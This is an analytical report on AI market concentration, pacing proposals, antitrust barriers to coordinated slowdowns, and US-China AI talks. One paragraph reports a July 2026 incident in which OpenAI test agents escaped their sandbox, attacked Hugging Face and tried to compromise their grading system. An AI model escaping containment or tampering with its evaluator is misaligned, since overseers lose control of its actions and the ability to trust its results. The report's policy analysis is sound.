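American competition law can do little about TSMC in Taiwan or ASML in the Netherlands, so governments compete over these parts of the chip supply chain with export controls and subsidies. China, which produces about 99% of the world's primary supply of gallium, a metal used in chips, banned exports of it to the United States in 2024. Akimitsu argues that the main danger is losing the supply altogether, not a higher price, since gallium is a tiny part of a chip's cost.

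A dominant chip supplier could slow every developer at once by selling fewer chips, but it has little commercial reason to do so while each developer is trying to buy more than the others.

### Competitors that fund one another

Anthropic's prospectus for its stock-market listing describes Amazon, Google and Microsoft as "investors, customers, distribution partners and competitors". According to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic grows more reliant on Google, Amazon, Microsoft*, sales through their clouds brought in 48% of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026, up from 11% in 2023. The prospectus warns that the three companies can see Anthropic's pricing and commercial terms, and could favour their own models.

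Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic’s New IPO Filing Shows Amazon, Google Will Own Over A Quarter* reports that the terms filed on 17 November gave Amazon 14.7% of the company and Google 13.7%, all in non-voting shares. Seven technology companies also agreed to buy $26 billion of shares at the listing. Sostav's *Amazon и Google получат почти 30% Anthropic после IPO* names them as Google, Microsoft, Nvidia, AMD, Broadcom, Micron and TSMC Partners, so the buyers include several of the chip industry's main suppliers. SpaceX, the parent company of SpaceXAI, also has business ties with Anthropic. Outsiders can't easily trace all these connections. Cape Fear Advisors' *Adding it Up* (2026) found 18 ties between Anthropic and its suppliers, investors and hosts, only four of which both sides named in their filings.

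A stake in a rival can soften competition. If Google takes a contract that would have earned Anthropic $100 million in profit, Google loses up to $13.7 million of that through its stake in Anthropic. It may also sell Anthropic less cloud computing. Amazon has a similar interest, and recorded $16.8 billion in pre-tax gains on its Anthropic investment in the first quarter of 2026, according to Fortune (2026). But losing less than 14 cents for each dollar of profit Anthropic loses won't stop Google from competing, and Anthropic has no such stake in Google to discourage it from competing.

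Anthropic's chief executive has called for pacing, but the contracts attached to the company's funding make growth more urgent. Anthropic has promised to spend at least $114.5 billion with Google, $110 billion with Amazon and $44.9 billion with Microsoft, whether or not it uses the computing power. It would still owe this $269 billion if it paused development, so slowing down would save it much less than it would save a firm that bought computing power only as needed. Amazon will release up to $15 billion of financing in stages as Anthropic reaches targets for computing capacity, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic IPO*. *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Google can tie $30 billion of its funding to revenue targets. Broadcom, which finances Anthropic's chips, charges 9% compound interest.

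Competition authorities have studied partnerships between cloud companies and AI developers but done little to stop them. In January 2025, staff at the US Federal Trade Commission reported on Microsoft's deals with OpenAI and on Amazon's and Google's with Anthropic. They warned that the deals could limit other developers' access to computing power and talent, make it harder for OpenAI and Anthropic to change cloud provider, and give the cloud companies sensitive information. Britain's Competition and Markets Authority examined the same partnerships in 2024 and 2025 and decided that none met the legal thresholds for a merger investigation, which doesn't show that the partnerships are harmless.

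### Would fewer firms hold back more easily?

Economists usually expect a small group to find it easier to limit competition. Suppose *n* equal firms keep prices high and together earn a profit of 1 in each period, so that each gets 1/*n*. A firm that undercuts the others takes the whole profit once, after which they all cut prices until nobody earns anything. Let δ, the discount factor, be what a dollar in the next period is worth today, allowing both for impatience and for the chance that the market ends. Keeping prices high is then worth (1/*n*)/(1 − δ) to each firm and undercutting is worth 1, so the arrangement can last if

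δ ≥ 1 − 1/*n*.

Cooperation requires a discount factor of at least 0.5 with two firms, 0.75 with four and 0.9 with ten. It is harder to sustain with more firms because each gets a smaller share of the market by cooperating but could still take the whole market by cheating.

A period lasts as long as the other firms need to notice cheating and respond. Rivals can see a price cut the same day, so δ is close to 1 and even ten firms could keep prices high. They may not discover a secret training run for a year. At a discount rate of 30% a year, δ is then about 0.77, which is enough for four firms to cooperate but not five. If there is also a 20% chance each year that someone gains a decisive lead and ends the contest, δ falls to about 0.62, which is enough for only two firms. So the number of firms matters most when cheating is hard to see and the contest may end soon, as many people expect with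 advanced AI.

Even firms that meet the condition could limit competition on price rather than on capability. Until 1978, the US government set airline fares, and airlines competed for passengers with more frequent flights and better service. AI developers that stopped competing on price might similarly put more effort into building the most capable model, since each customer they won would bring in more profit.

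### Why two may race harder than ten

Suppose several firms spend money to win a prize worth 100, and each firm's chance of winning equals its share of the total spending. In equilibrium, each firm spends 100(*n* − 1)/*n*². With two firms, each spends 25. With ten, each spends 9, because a firm with nine rivals gains less from extra spending. The ten firms spend more in total, 90 compared with 50. But if the danger depends on how fast the leading developer moves, as in Fudenberg and Koh's model, each firm's spending matters more than the total.

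How hard firms compete also depends on the gap between them. In *Racing with Uncertainty* (1987), the economists Christopher Harris and John Vickers modelled a race between two firms and found that both try harder as the gap narrows. A firm that is far behind has little chance of catching up, so the leader can relax. Two developers that keep exchanging the lead, as the top AI companies do, could not relax in this way.

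This is compatible with Armstrong and colleagues' finding that more teams usually mean more danger. Their model draws each team's capability at random, so an extra team tends to reduce the gap between first and second place. But when a market narrows, the weakest firms tend to leave first, and the gap between the top two stays the same. If everyone knows everyone's capability, the leader in the model would therefore take exactly the same risk after eight competitors below the top two had gone bankrupt.

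A merger between the top two companies, by contrast, would leave the leader further ahead of its nearest rival. The larger lead might allow more room for precautions, but competition authorities are most likely to block this kind of merger.

Events in 2026 give little support to the idea that fewer firms would compete less. Anthropic and OpenAI took a larger share of business spending on AI while developers cut prices and released new models within days of one another. One year can't show that concentration increased competition, but competition clearly continued as the market narrowed.

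### Concentration and cooperation

If the market narrowed to a single developer, competition would have ended through absorption, not cooperation. That developer could slow down because no rival was close, or keep going at full speed because its owners wanted the profits. Cooperating developers can respond if one of them speeds up, but a monopolist would have no competitors to respond, which is one reason to worry about a single actor holding power.

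High profits in a narrow market also attract new competitors, as SpaceXAI's growth suggests. If two firms had a quiet understanding to slow down, a new competitor would have no reason to follow it, and the two would have to bring it in or start racing again.

Even if every American developer merged into one firm, it would still compete with China's developers, and might have more money to race them with. In a broad sample of 164 advanced models released in 2025, Akimitsu counts 79 from Chinese organisations and 68 from American ones. He finds the market fragmented by company but highly concentrated by country.

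## Can competing companies agree to slow down?

AI companies promised restraint before they had much of a lead to give up. In its 2018 charter, OpenAI promised to stop competing with another project and start helping it if that project came close to building AGI first, shared OpenAI's values, and took safety seriously. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance of the project succeeding within two years.

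The pledge would remove a rival late in a race, when a developer close to success has the most reason to skip precautions. But OpenAI decides for itself whether a rival shares its values and how close that rival is to success. Since developers tend to trust themselves more than their rivals, none is likely to stand aside. OpenAI is still competing with all its rivals eight years after making the pledge.

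In a May 2023 post, Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever of OpenAI suggested that developers coordinate, either through a government-led project or through a collective agreement to limit the growth of AI capability, according to Tiền Phong's *OpenAI kêu gọi kìm hãm trí tuệ nhân tạo*. But they also wrote that stopping superintelligence would be risky and difficult because it would take something like global surveillance, as Cuthbertson (2023) reported in *ChatGPT creator says AI ‘superintelligence’ is impossible to stop*. Two months later, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft founded the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that supports safety research and shared practices but doesn't limit how fast its members build AI. Amazon and Meta later joined.

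The companies then weakened some of their individual promises. In April 2025, OpenAI stopped testing models before release for their ability to persuade or manipulate people, Goldman and Kahn (2025) reported in *OpenAI updated its safety framework*. The revised framework also allowed OpenAI to relax its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Anthropic promised in 2023 to pause if its safeguards fell behind its models, but removed that commitment in February 2026. Semafor reported that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

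A company can reasonably make its restraint depend on what its rivals do, because stopping alone may only make it fall behind. But if two companies each promise to hold back unless the other goes ahead, both can go ahead without breaking their promises.

### A letter, an essay and an accord

An accident in July 2026 revived the idea of a joint slowdown. OpenAI was testing how well about 1,200 AI agents (programs that carry out tasks on their own) could exploit software flaws. The agents escaped their isolated environment. Hundreds of them attacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, and tried to compromise the system grading them, according to Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements*. Altman said the attack had forced OpenAI to pause its training, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

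On 28 July, employees of the leading developers published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". More than 1,200 of them signed it, including Anthropic's Dario Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, according to Fortune (2026). They asked the US government to help build the tools for a slowdown in case one became necessary. That is a much smaller request than a slowdown itself, and signing required nothing of their employers. But it showed that senior people at competing companies wanted the option to slow down.

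Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, turned the slogan into a plan on 12 September. He had two reasons for acting. AI was doing more and more of the work of building the next generation of AI, a process called recursive self-improvement. And he feared that within six to 12 months, a more capable swarm with the same faults as OpenAI's could take over the whole internet. His plan has three steps:

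1. Each frontier developer gives outside evaluators ongoing access like that of an employee, so that they can check its safety practices and report incidents.
2. Developers in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with government help where the law stands in the way.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

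Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for anyone else. In 2023, Amodei thought a slowdown made little sense because models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about dangerous behaviour. He thinks researchers can learn a lot from today's models, and that an extra year or two of study could greatly reduce the risk.

According to Miller (2026), in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, Altman and Elon Musk backed the essay the same day, and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind endorsed a version of it. OpenAI also made a specific commitment to admit outside evaluators, but agreeing that frontier AI development needs pacing doesn't commit a company to any particular speed.

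On 29 September, President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceXAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee for each company. Trump called it morally binding, but no court can enforce it. The accord could still be useful, because an auditor who knows a company's safety practices could later check whether it keeps to a limit on the pace of AI development, if the companies first set one.

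### Two proposals on one day

Anthropic and OpenAI both published more detailed proposals on 30 November. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, an essay from June, Amodei had already asked for mandatory testing by outsiders and for government power to block the release of dangerous models, as with aircraft. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, extends these controls to earlier stages of development. He wants a federal law that would:

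- require companies to assess risks before training a frontier model or using it internally;
- have government agencies, or evaluators they license, test models and block dangerous ones;
- place embedded evaluators in every frontier company;
- impose a waiting period before a significantly more capable model can help build its successors;
- let a qualified agency set capability thresholds, and block models that cross them without the required safety and security measures.

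According to Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026), which opposes the plan, the wait would start at 60 to 90 days, and the agency could lengthen it substantially. Amodei compares it to a control rod in a nuclear reactor.

Researchers could keep working with the previous model during the wait, so the delay would cost less than its full length. Suppose a new model lets them work *s* times as fast as the old one. A wait of *W* days then costs them

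*W*(1 − 1/*s*)

days of work at the new speed. If the new model is 10% faster, a 90-day wait costs about eight days. If it doubles their speed, the wait costs 45 days, and if it makes them ten times as fast, 81 days. The rule would therefore slow companies little while self-improvement is modest and much more once it takes off. Even if training took no time at all, a company could go through only about four generations of models a year.

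Altman and Brockman take a different approach in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, arguing for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. The limits could rise over time as safeguards improve and human capabilities grow, and developers would have to demonstrate adequate safeguards before passing each threshold, according to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026). The first test would be whether people can reliably monitor what a model is doing. The idea builds on a 22 November essay by OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, according to Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026).

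OpenAI would measure capability partly by perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts text. If a model gives probability *p*ᵢ to each piece of text that actually comes next, its perplexity over *N* pieces is

exp(−(1/*N*) Σ ln *p*ᵢ).

A perplexity of 8 means that, on average, the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among eight equally likely continuations. A lower number is better.

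Pachocki admits that laboratories calculate perplexity differently, as UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) reports. One reason is that they divide text into pieces of different lengths. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, but one divides it into 1,000 pieces and the other into 800. If the first has a perplexity of 8, the second has 8^(1000/800), or about 13.5. Developers could fix this by measuring perplexity per character on the same unpublished text. A harder problem is that training a model to carry out long tasks can make it more dangerous without making it better at predicting text. OpenAI wants other evaluations used alongside perplexity, and a limit would depend heavily on them.

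| | Amodei | Altman and Brockman |
|---|---|---|
| When limits apply | When a model crosses an agency's thresholds | When a model reaches agreed capability thresholds |
| What the developer must show | That it has the required safety and security measures | That it has adequate safeguards, starting with monitoring |
| Who enforces the limits | Government agencies, with licensed evaluators | Not specified |

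UA.News sees enforcement as the main difference between the two plans. Altman and Brockman ask other developers to join them in promising never to build superintelligence if it means giving up human control, but they don't explain what would happen to a developer that broke the promise. In its blueprint for a federal framework, OpenAI does argue that democratic processes, not any one company, should determine the pace of AI. But Amodei's plan for pacing is much closer to something a legislature could pass.

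### What the companies gave up

Anthropic postponed pretraining of its next generation of models from November to January. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model gains its basic abilities. *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026) lists several other steps. The company is holding back general release of new frontier models until it gets better at detecting misuse. It has moved dozens of technical staff from building capabilities to safety and security, and is moving more than 100 others. It also waits 14 days after training a frontier model before using it for research to improve future models.

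Amodei calls the delay of at least six weeks very substantial, and because leads are so short, Anthropic could miss a period as the leading company. But it continued smaller-scale research, which makes up for part of the delay.

Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* questions whether this was restraint. Nobody outside Anthropic saw the original schedule or can check when training begins. In its prospectus of 26 October, Anthropic had already told investors about a delay of more than a month to protect the model from theft, a step a company might take for commercial reasons. Anthropic also released Claude Opus 5.5 ten days after the first essay, and Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 ten days before its shares began trading.

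Some delay probably did happen, because a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk. The continued releases aren't evidence against it, since postponing a training run affects products months later. But the public can't tell how much of the delay Anthropic would have chosen without any concern for the pace of AI. A better example of restraint at a company's own expense came earlier in the year, when Anthropic held back its Mythos model from February to June. Amodei later wrote that Anthropic had probably lost much of a lead of several months as a result. That is also Anthropic's own estimate, but keeping a finished model off the market is easier to recognise as a sacrifice than changing the date of a training run.

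OpenAI has also slowed down out of caution. In September it paused training and evaluation of its most capable models, which it says put it at a real competitive disadvantage. Business Today's *Sam Altman warns of AI takeover* reports that Brockman said the company had paused a quarter of its production engineering projects during a security drive. These pauses were real, but they were partly meant to fix a problem, because OpenAI had just failed to contain its own agents. The company still released GPT-6.2 Astra in November.

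Both companies therefore slowed down somewhat, but each acted alone and decides for itself when to speed up again. Their joint action was mostly parallel announcements: the endorsements of 12 September, the accord, and the general principles of 30 November. In November, ANI's *Human control must set limits on superintelligence, says OpenAIs Sam Altman* cited a Washington Post report that leading developers had kept releasing advanced models despite calling for a slowdown.

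Embedded evaluators could change that by providing the quick detection that self-enforced pacing needs. In his September essay, quoted by Ball (2026) in *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*, Amodei gave a good reason for having them, which is that Anthropic chooses what to leave out of its own risk reports, however long they are. But thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thinks the developers have not given evaluators the full access they promised, partly to protect trade secrets.

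OpenAI also has some safety obligations that state officials can enforce. When it restructured, state attorneys general secured commitments from it on safety and security decisions, according to the campaign Not For Private Gain (2026). These commitments do not bind OpenAI's competitors.

### Why an agreement could be illegal

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American competition law, has banned agreements in restraint of trade since 1890. It doesn't apply to a company acting alone, so Anthropic may delay its own model indefinitely. If Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to wait six weeks each, a court could view the agreement as two competitors restricting what they offer their customers. The law firm Holland & Knight warns that pacing agreements raise significant problems for this reason. Executives can go to prison for serious violations, and private plaintiffs can recover three times their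 losses.

The obvious defence is that the agreement makes the public safer, but the Supreme Court rejected a similar argument in 1978 in *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States*. The society had forbidden its members to bid against one another on price, arguing that cheap work might lead to dangerous buildings. The Court held that the Sherman Act is based on the assumption that competition is good for the public, including for the quality and safety of what people buy. Defendants can justify an agreement by showing that it helps competition, but not by arguing that competition itself is harmful. In 1986, the Court rejected a similar argument from dentists who said they were protecting their patients' care by jointly refusing to send X-rays to insurers.

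Courts have good reasons for this. Almost any cartel can claim to serve some public benefit, and judges are badly placed to decide how much competition society should give up for it. If the law is wrong for an industry, Congress can change it.

An earlier case shows the danger of letting competitors decide together how fast to innovate. In 1969, the US Justice Department accused the large American carmakers of conspiring for years to delay pollution-control equipment. They settled without admitting guilt and agreed not to restrain one another's work on it. A slowdown can harm the public as well as protect it, and the companies involved have an interest in presenting a harmful slowdown as a protective one.

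Competitors can usually still cooperate on safety by sharing warnings about attacks, developing common tests and publishing standards, because none of this requires them to hold back a product. An agreement to slow down is harder to defend because its purpose is to limit competition on capability.

### What could the government approve?

Developers have asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad antitrust exemption that would allow a coordinated slowdown, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. PYMNTS's *Lawmakers Question AI Industry Push for Antitrust Waiver* describes Amodei's request as a narrow one, for coordination on safety measures. The scope of the request matters because companies could do much of that safety coordination under existing law.

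Officials of both parties have been sceptical of an antitrust exemption. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* quotes Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, as saying that regulation combined with an exemption "sure sounds like moat-digging". Stanley Woodward, who heads the Justice Department's antitrust division, thinks existing law leaves enough room for safety work and offered to meet any laboratory with a concern. His predecessor Jonathan Kanter argued that legitimate collaboration on safety needs no exemption, because the law doesn't forbid it.

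Kanter's argument is convincing for sharing information and using common tests, but it leaves open whether companies can agree to slow down. Woodward pointed to a 2014 government statement that reassured companies about sharing technical information on cyber threats. Mondaq notes that this model may not cover coordination on capabilities, release dates or the pace of development.

The form of approval also matters, since customers can sue even if the government won't.

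| Route | Could it cover a joint limit on pace? | Protection from private suits |
|---|---|---|
| Agency guidance or a review of one specific plan | If the agency accepts the plan | None guaranteed |
| Registration under the National Cooperative Research and Production Act | Probably not, because it covers joint research, not limits on members' separate research | Single instead of triple damages |
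| A government-sponsored agreement under the Defense Production Act | Perhaps, if officials find that national defence requires it | A legal defence for acts within the agreement |
| A new exemption from Congress | Yes | As much as Congress grants |
| A law that limits pace directly | Needs no agreement | Companies that obey it have not conspired |

Informal encouragement from the White House would not protect the AI companies from antitrust liability. In *United States v. Socony-Vacuum Oil* (1940), oil companies argued that officials had known about and approved their scheme to support petrol prices. The Supreme Court held that such approval gave them no immunity. The AI companies would run the same risk if they treated the accord as permission to agree on a schedule.

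Competing companies can safely ask together for a law that would slow them all down. Since 1961, the U.S. Supreme Court has held that competitors may jointly lobby the government, even for rules that would reduce competition. Legislation is therefore the safest legal route to a common pace, and the only one that binds developers who don't want to join.

### The lawsuit of 18 September

Six days after Amodei's first essay, four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google, accusing them of illegally agreeing to slow AI. *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) reports that the plaintiffs built their complaint from the companies' public statements. Amodei had written that coordinating on pace would need an antitrust waiver, and Altman had said OpenAI would not wait for one. The suit is a proposed class action alleging harm to people who pay for the companies'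 products, according to AP's *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026).

The plaintiffs don't need a signed contract, because the Supreme Court held in *Interstate Circuit v. United States* (1939) that competitors can form a conspiracy by knowingly accepting an invitation to join a common plan. The plaintiffs can present Amodei's essay as the invitation and the replies as acceptance. The companies can answer that each of them stated an opinion and then made its own decisions. They can cite *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007), in which the Court required plaintiffs to offer facts that suggest an actual agreement, not just competitors behaving alike.

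The companies can also point to the models they kept releasing. Those releases make critics doubt the companies' restraint, but they would help in court, because subscribers who received better models in September and November will struggle to show that a slowdown harmed them. The plaintiffs would have a stronger case if the companies had visibly slowed down together. A case filed in mid-September would normally still be awaiting its first important ruling in December. Until that ruling, a company's lawyers have good reason to insist that every delay is unilateral.

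### Whom would the rules protect?

In 2025, David Sacks accused Anthropic of using fear to pursue regulatory capture, in which a company shapes its industry's rules in its own favor. Established companies can often afford rules that would ruin a newcomer, because audits and lawyers are fixed costs. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* makes this case and adds that the proposed evaluators may not be independent. It points to METR's indirect personal and financial ties to Anthropic, though METR says it takes no money from AI companies. It also reports that Anthropic is paying Accenture $1 billion over five years to be another evaluator.

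The critics' most specific evidence is a draft law that Anthropic circulated in Congress. Hot Air reports that the draft defined frontier models as those trained with at least 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. Today's leading models use about 10²⁷, a hundred times as many, and California and New York set their thresholds at 10²⁶. Training a model with 10²⁵ operations costs about $14 million, assuming a chip that performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second costs roughly $2 an hour. Many companies without the money to compete with Anthropic could afford that. The cost will fall as chips improve, so a fixed threshold would cover smaller and smaller developers each year.

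Amodei replies that the rules he supports apply entirely or disproportionately to frontier companies, and Lawfare notes that he has repeatedly asked lawmakers to spare smaller ones. The draft doesn't fit that aim well. UA.News reports that after it leaked in October, one of Anthropic's leading lobbyists promised to revise it, including its treatment of state laws. A threshold that rises with the frontier, or that depends on tested capabilities, would address much of the objection.

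Other parts of his proposal are hard to explain as an attempt to protect Anthropic. A company seeking protection would usually want one lenient federal law that overrides state laws and shields it from lawsuits. In the passages thezvi quotes, Amodei wants states to be able to pass stricter rules in most areas, and says companies that obey the law should still be liable for harm. The waiting period would also hurt the company with the best new model most, and Anthropic hopes to be that company. The economist Alex Tabarrok, whom UA.News cites, adds that regulatory capture usually happens slowly and out of sight, while the argument over AI is public and most people are already wary of the industry.

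None of this proves good motives, but motives may matter less than who controls the limits. An antitrust exemption would let the largest developers choose the pace among themselves, perhaps in private, so Ferguson's objection applies to it directly. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the request for an exemption a ruse. Under a law, legislators could set public thresholds high enough to spare small companies, and change them if they protected incumbents. Fear of capture is therefore a stronger argument against the exemption Amodei requested in September than against the law he proposed in November.

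Other critics think the law would be too weak. thezvi supports most of it but doubts that risk reports and tests would have any force, since a company could follow the wording while ignoring the purpose. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) reports that safety experts don't expect the law to prevent the most dangerous advances. Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have proposed a permanent ban on superintelligent AI instead. Amodei rejects even a pause as infeasible and undesirable, in part because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. An American law couldn't make Chinese developers wait the 90 days it could impose on American ones.

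## How far have the United States and China cooperated?

The United States and China have never agreed that AI developers in either country should wait, and only Beijing can make Chinese developers do so. Since 2024, the two governments have agreed to talk about AI, to warn each other of accidents and to keep people involved in some military decisions. Over the same period, Washington has tightened its limits on the chips and models that China can use.

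### Two steps in 2024

US and Chinese officials met in Geneva in May 2024 to discuss AI. According to MacCarthy and Schonander (2026), in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, the Americans sent technical experts, led by Tarun Chhabra of the White House and Seth Center of the State Department. China's team, by contrast, included political and foreign policy officials, and the conversation drifted towards politics and trade.

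That November, Presidents Biden and Xi both affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. MacCarthy and Schonander point out that neither side's restraint depended on the other's. Each government already thought the restraint wise for its own reasons, and the diplomats negotiated only the timing and setting of the announcement. The statement therefore required neither side to give anything up, though it may have made each a little less afraid that the other would automate the decision to launch.

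The official talks then lapsed. In July 2026, Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026) described the coming round as the first dialogue on AI under the Trump administration. More than two years passed between rounds, and the presidency changed in that time, so Jervis' warning that governments can't bind their successors applies even to talks.

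### Beijing and Washington

Trump and Xi returned to the subject in Beijing in May 2026, a month after Anthropic announced that its Mythos model could find unknown flaws in software. According to Malay Mail (2026), US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two countries would set up a "protocol", particularly to keep such models away from non-state actors. The Chinese foreign ministry confirmed a vaguer agreement that the two governments would hold a dialogue on AI, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026).

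Bessent's goal would be hard to reach through talks alone, because non-state actors can already download China's open-weight models and American policy also encourages open models. Both governments would have to change their own approach to pursue the goal seriously.

The next talks took place just before Xi's state visit to Washington in September, as part of wider consultations on the economy and trade, according to Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026). At the talks, Bessent pressed for a way to report AI incidents. *U.S. and China propose AI risk notification mechanism ahead of Trump-Xi talks* (Sedensky, 2026) describes the proposal as an alert system for incidents that threaten national security.

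*China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, lists two agreements on AI from the summit. The governments set up a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits, with the next exchange due in November, and agreed to create a communication channel for AI incidents. The American text, quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026), is almost identical but uses the Trump administration's new name for AI, "super intelligence", or SI. The two militaries also agreed to finish a memorandum on crisis communication as soon as possible.

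Neither text defines an incident. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) notes that it was unclear which incidents would justify using the channel or what each side would tell the other. A week later, the headline of *U.S. to propose emergency AI notification system with China* (Brown, 2026) still described the system as a U.S. proposal yet to be made.

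The presidents also differed in how much cooperation they wanted. Xi said the two countries should draw on each other's strengths in AI instead of guarding against each other, and should work together to prevent misuse, according to Hindustan Times' *‘Respect, fairness, reciprocity’*. Trump said he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve America's lead, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

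### Shenzhen

Trump and Xi met again for about an hour on 19 November, during the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation summit in Shenzhen. Xi spoke of building on recent progress and managing differences, according to *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026).

The next day, Bessent told CNBC that the presidents had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions made by AI, and that AI shouldn't act autonomously in major military actions (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Trump spoke only of "joint guardrails" (Frudd, *Trump And Xi Agreed AI ‘Should Not Be Allowed To Be Autonomous’*, 2026). VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military AI* notes that no written statement from the talks includes the agreement.

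Bessent's wording can be read two ways. If the rule covers every military decision, it could forbid a warship's automatic defences from shooting down a missile when the crew has only seconds to react. If it covers only major actions, someone has to decide which actions are major. "Involved" is also vague, since an officer who approves a hundred targets a minute on a machine's advice is in some sense involved. According to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, neither government has publicly explained how the agreement would work or how anyone would monitor it.

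These details matter because both armed forces want AI to help them act faster. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that China's military seeks an advantage by deciding faster than its adversaries. He fears that without clear limits, commanders under wartime pressure will come to rely on AI's recommendations. On 30 September, days after Xi left Washington, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command to expand the American military's use of AI and drones.

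The Shenzhen understanding covers more decisions than the 2024 statement on nuclear weapons, but it is less firm. Both governments published the 2024 statement, while the evidence for the Shenzhen understanding is what Bessent said in an interview.

Trump's remarks that week seemed to conflict. At the summit he said America opposed "any form of globalist regulation or anything to control or stifle" the technology. Afterwards he told Fox News that he and Xi both wanted moderate safety regulations and would work on them together, though not if the rules destroyed trillions of dollars of value. The statements could be consistent if he meant that each country should write its own rules. Beijing wants more than national rules. After the September summit, a foreign ministry spokesman again sought a central role for the United Nations, according to Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important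 pathway' for global governance*.

### Did the November round happen?

There is no clear public record of a separate round of the AI dialogue in November. The Korea Times had suggested that the "next exchange" might just mean the presidents' meeting in Shenzhen. Bessent said on 10 November that this meeting would advance the dialogue. He also expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, but neither he nor Trump reported afterwards that this had happened.

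If the presidents' hour-long meeting in Shenzhen was the November round of talks, it can't have covered testing methods in much depth, because they also discussed trade and nuclear weapons. Experts may have met without publicity. But after the Geneva talks, MacCarthy and Schonander wanted both countries to send senior officials and technical specialists together, and nobody has shown that they have.

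Trump and Xi are due to meet for the fourth time this year at the G20 summit in Miami on 14 and 15 December. Trump has said Xi will attend, according to AiF's *Трамп заявил, что Си Цзиньпин посетит саммит G20 в Майами* (2026). Trade may take up much of the meeting, because the two governments still have to complete $30 billion of tariff cuts in each direction and their trade truce expires on 10 January.

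### Chips

On 16 November, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department tightened its restrictions on China's access to advanced AI chips. The new rules also cover data centres in other countries, where Chinese companies had been able to rent computing power they couldn't buy. In July, Asia Times (2026) had reported that Chinese commentators predicted Washington would tighten its controls even as it sought talks on AI.

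Nvidia's H200 is still the most advanced chip China can buy under licence. Bessent says Chinese companies have ordered few because China is trying to build its own supply, though he thinks China is probably many years behind. If China doesn't want the H200, the United States can't get much in return for selling it.

The two governments have bargained over technology restrictions before. In July 2025, Washington again allowed Nvidia to sell its H20 chip to China, as part of a deal in which Beijing eased its controls on rare earths, according to the Australian Institute of International Affairs' *AI's Great Power Paradox*. China processes about 90% of these minerals, which electronics manufacturers need. The deal shows that export controls are negotiable, but it made AI development easier for China in exchange for raw materials. An agreement to slow AI development would have to offer countries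 something in return for the delay.

### Copying

American developers also accuse Chinese companies of copying their models through distillation, which means training one model on another's answers. In January 2025, OpenAI said it had evidence that DeepSeek had distilled OpenAI's models. In February 2026, Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude.

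The accusers compete with the accused, and the number of exchanges doesn't show how much any Chinese model improved. If copying did help a lot, an American slowdown might slow China too, because Chinese developers would have less to learn from if American companies released nothing new. That would weaken one common argument against a slowdown. But Chinese developers also do original research, which they could continue.

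Asia Times expected intellectual property to be near the top of the agenda in September, but China's list of the summit's results doesn't mention it.

### Access to American models

Anthropic gave selected organisations early access to Mythos so they could fix the flaws it found. By July the group had grown to 150 organisations in 15 countries, none of them Chinese, and Anthropic's chief executive had refused a Chinese think tank's request for access.

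In June, the US government issued an order against foreign use of Anthropic's best models, three days after the company released Claude Fable 5, a version of Mythos with safeguards. Anthropic responded by withdrawing Fable from the public, so Americans lost access too. The government later lifted the controls on Fable, but in July it still limited Mythos 5 to approved American users.

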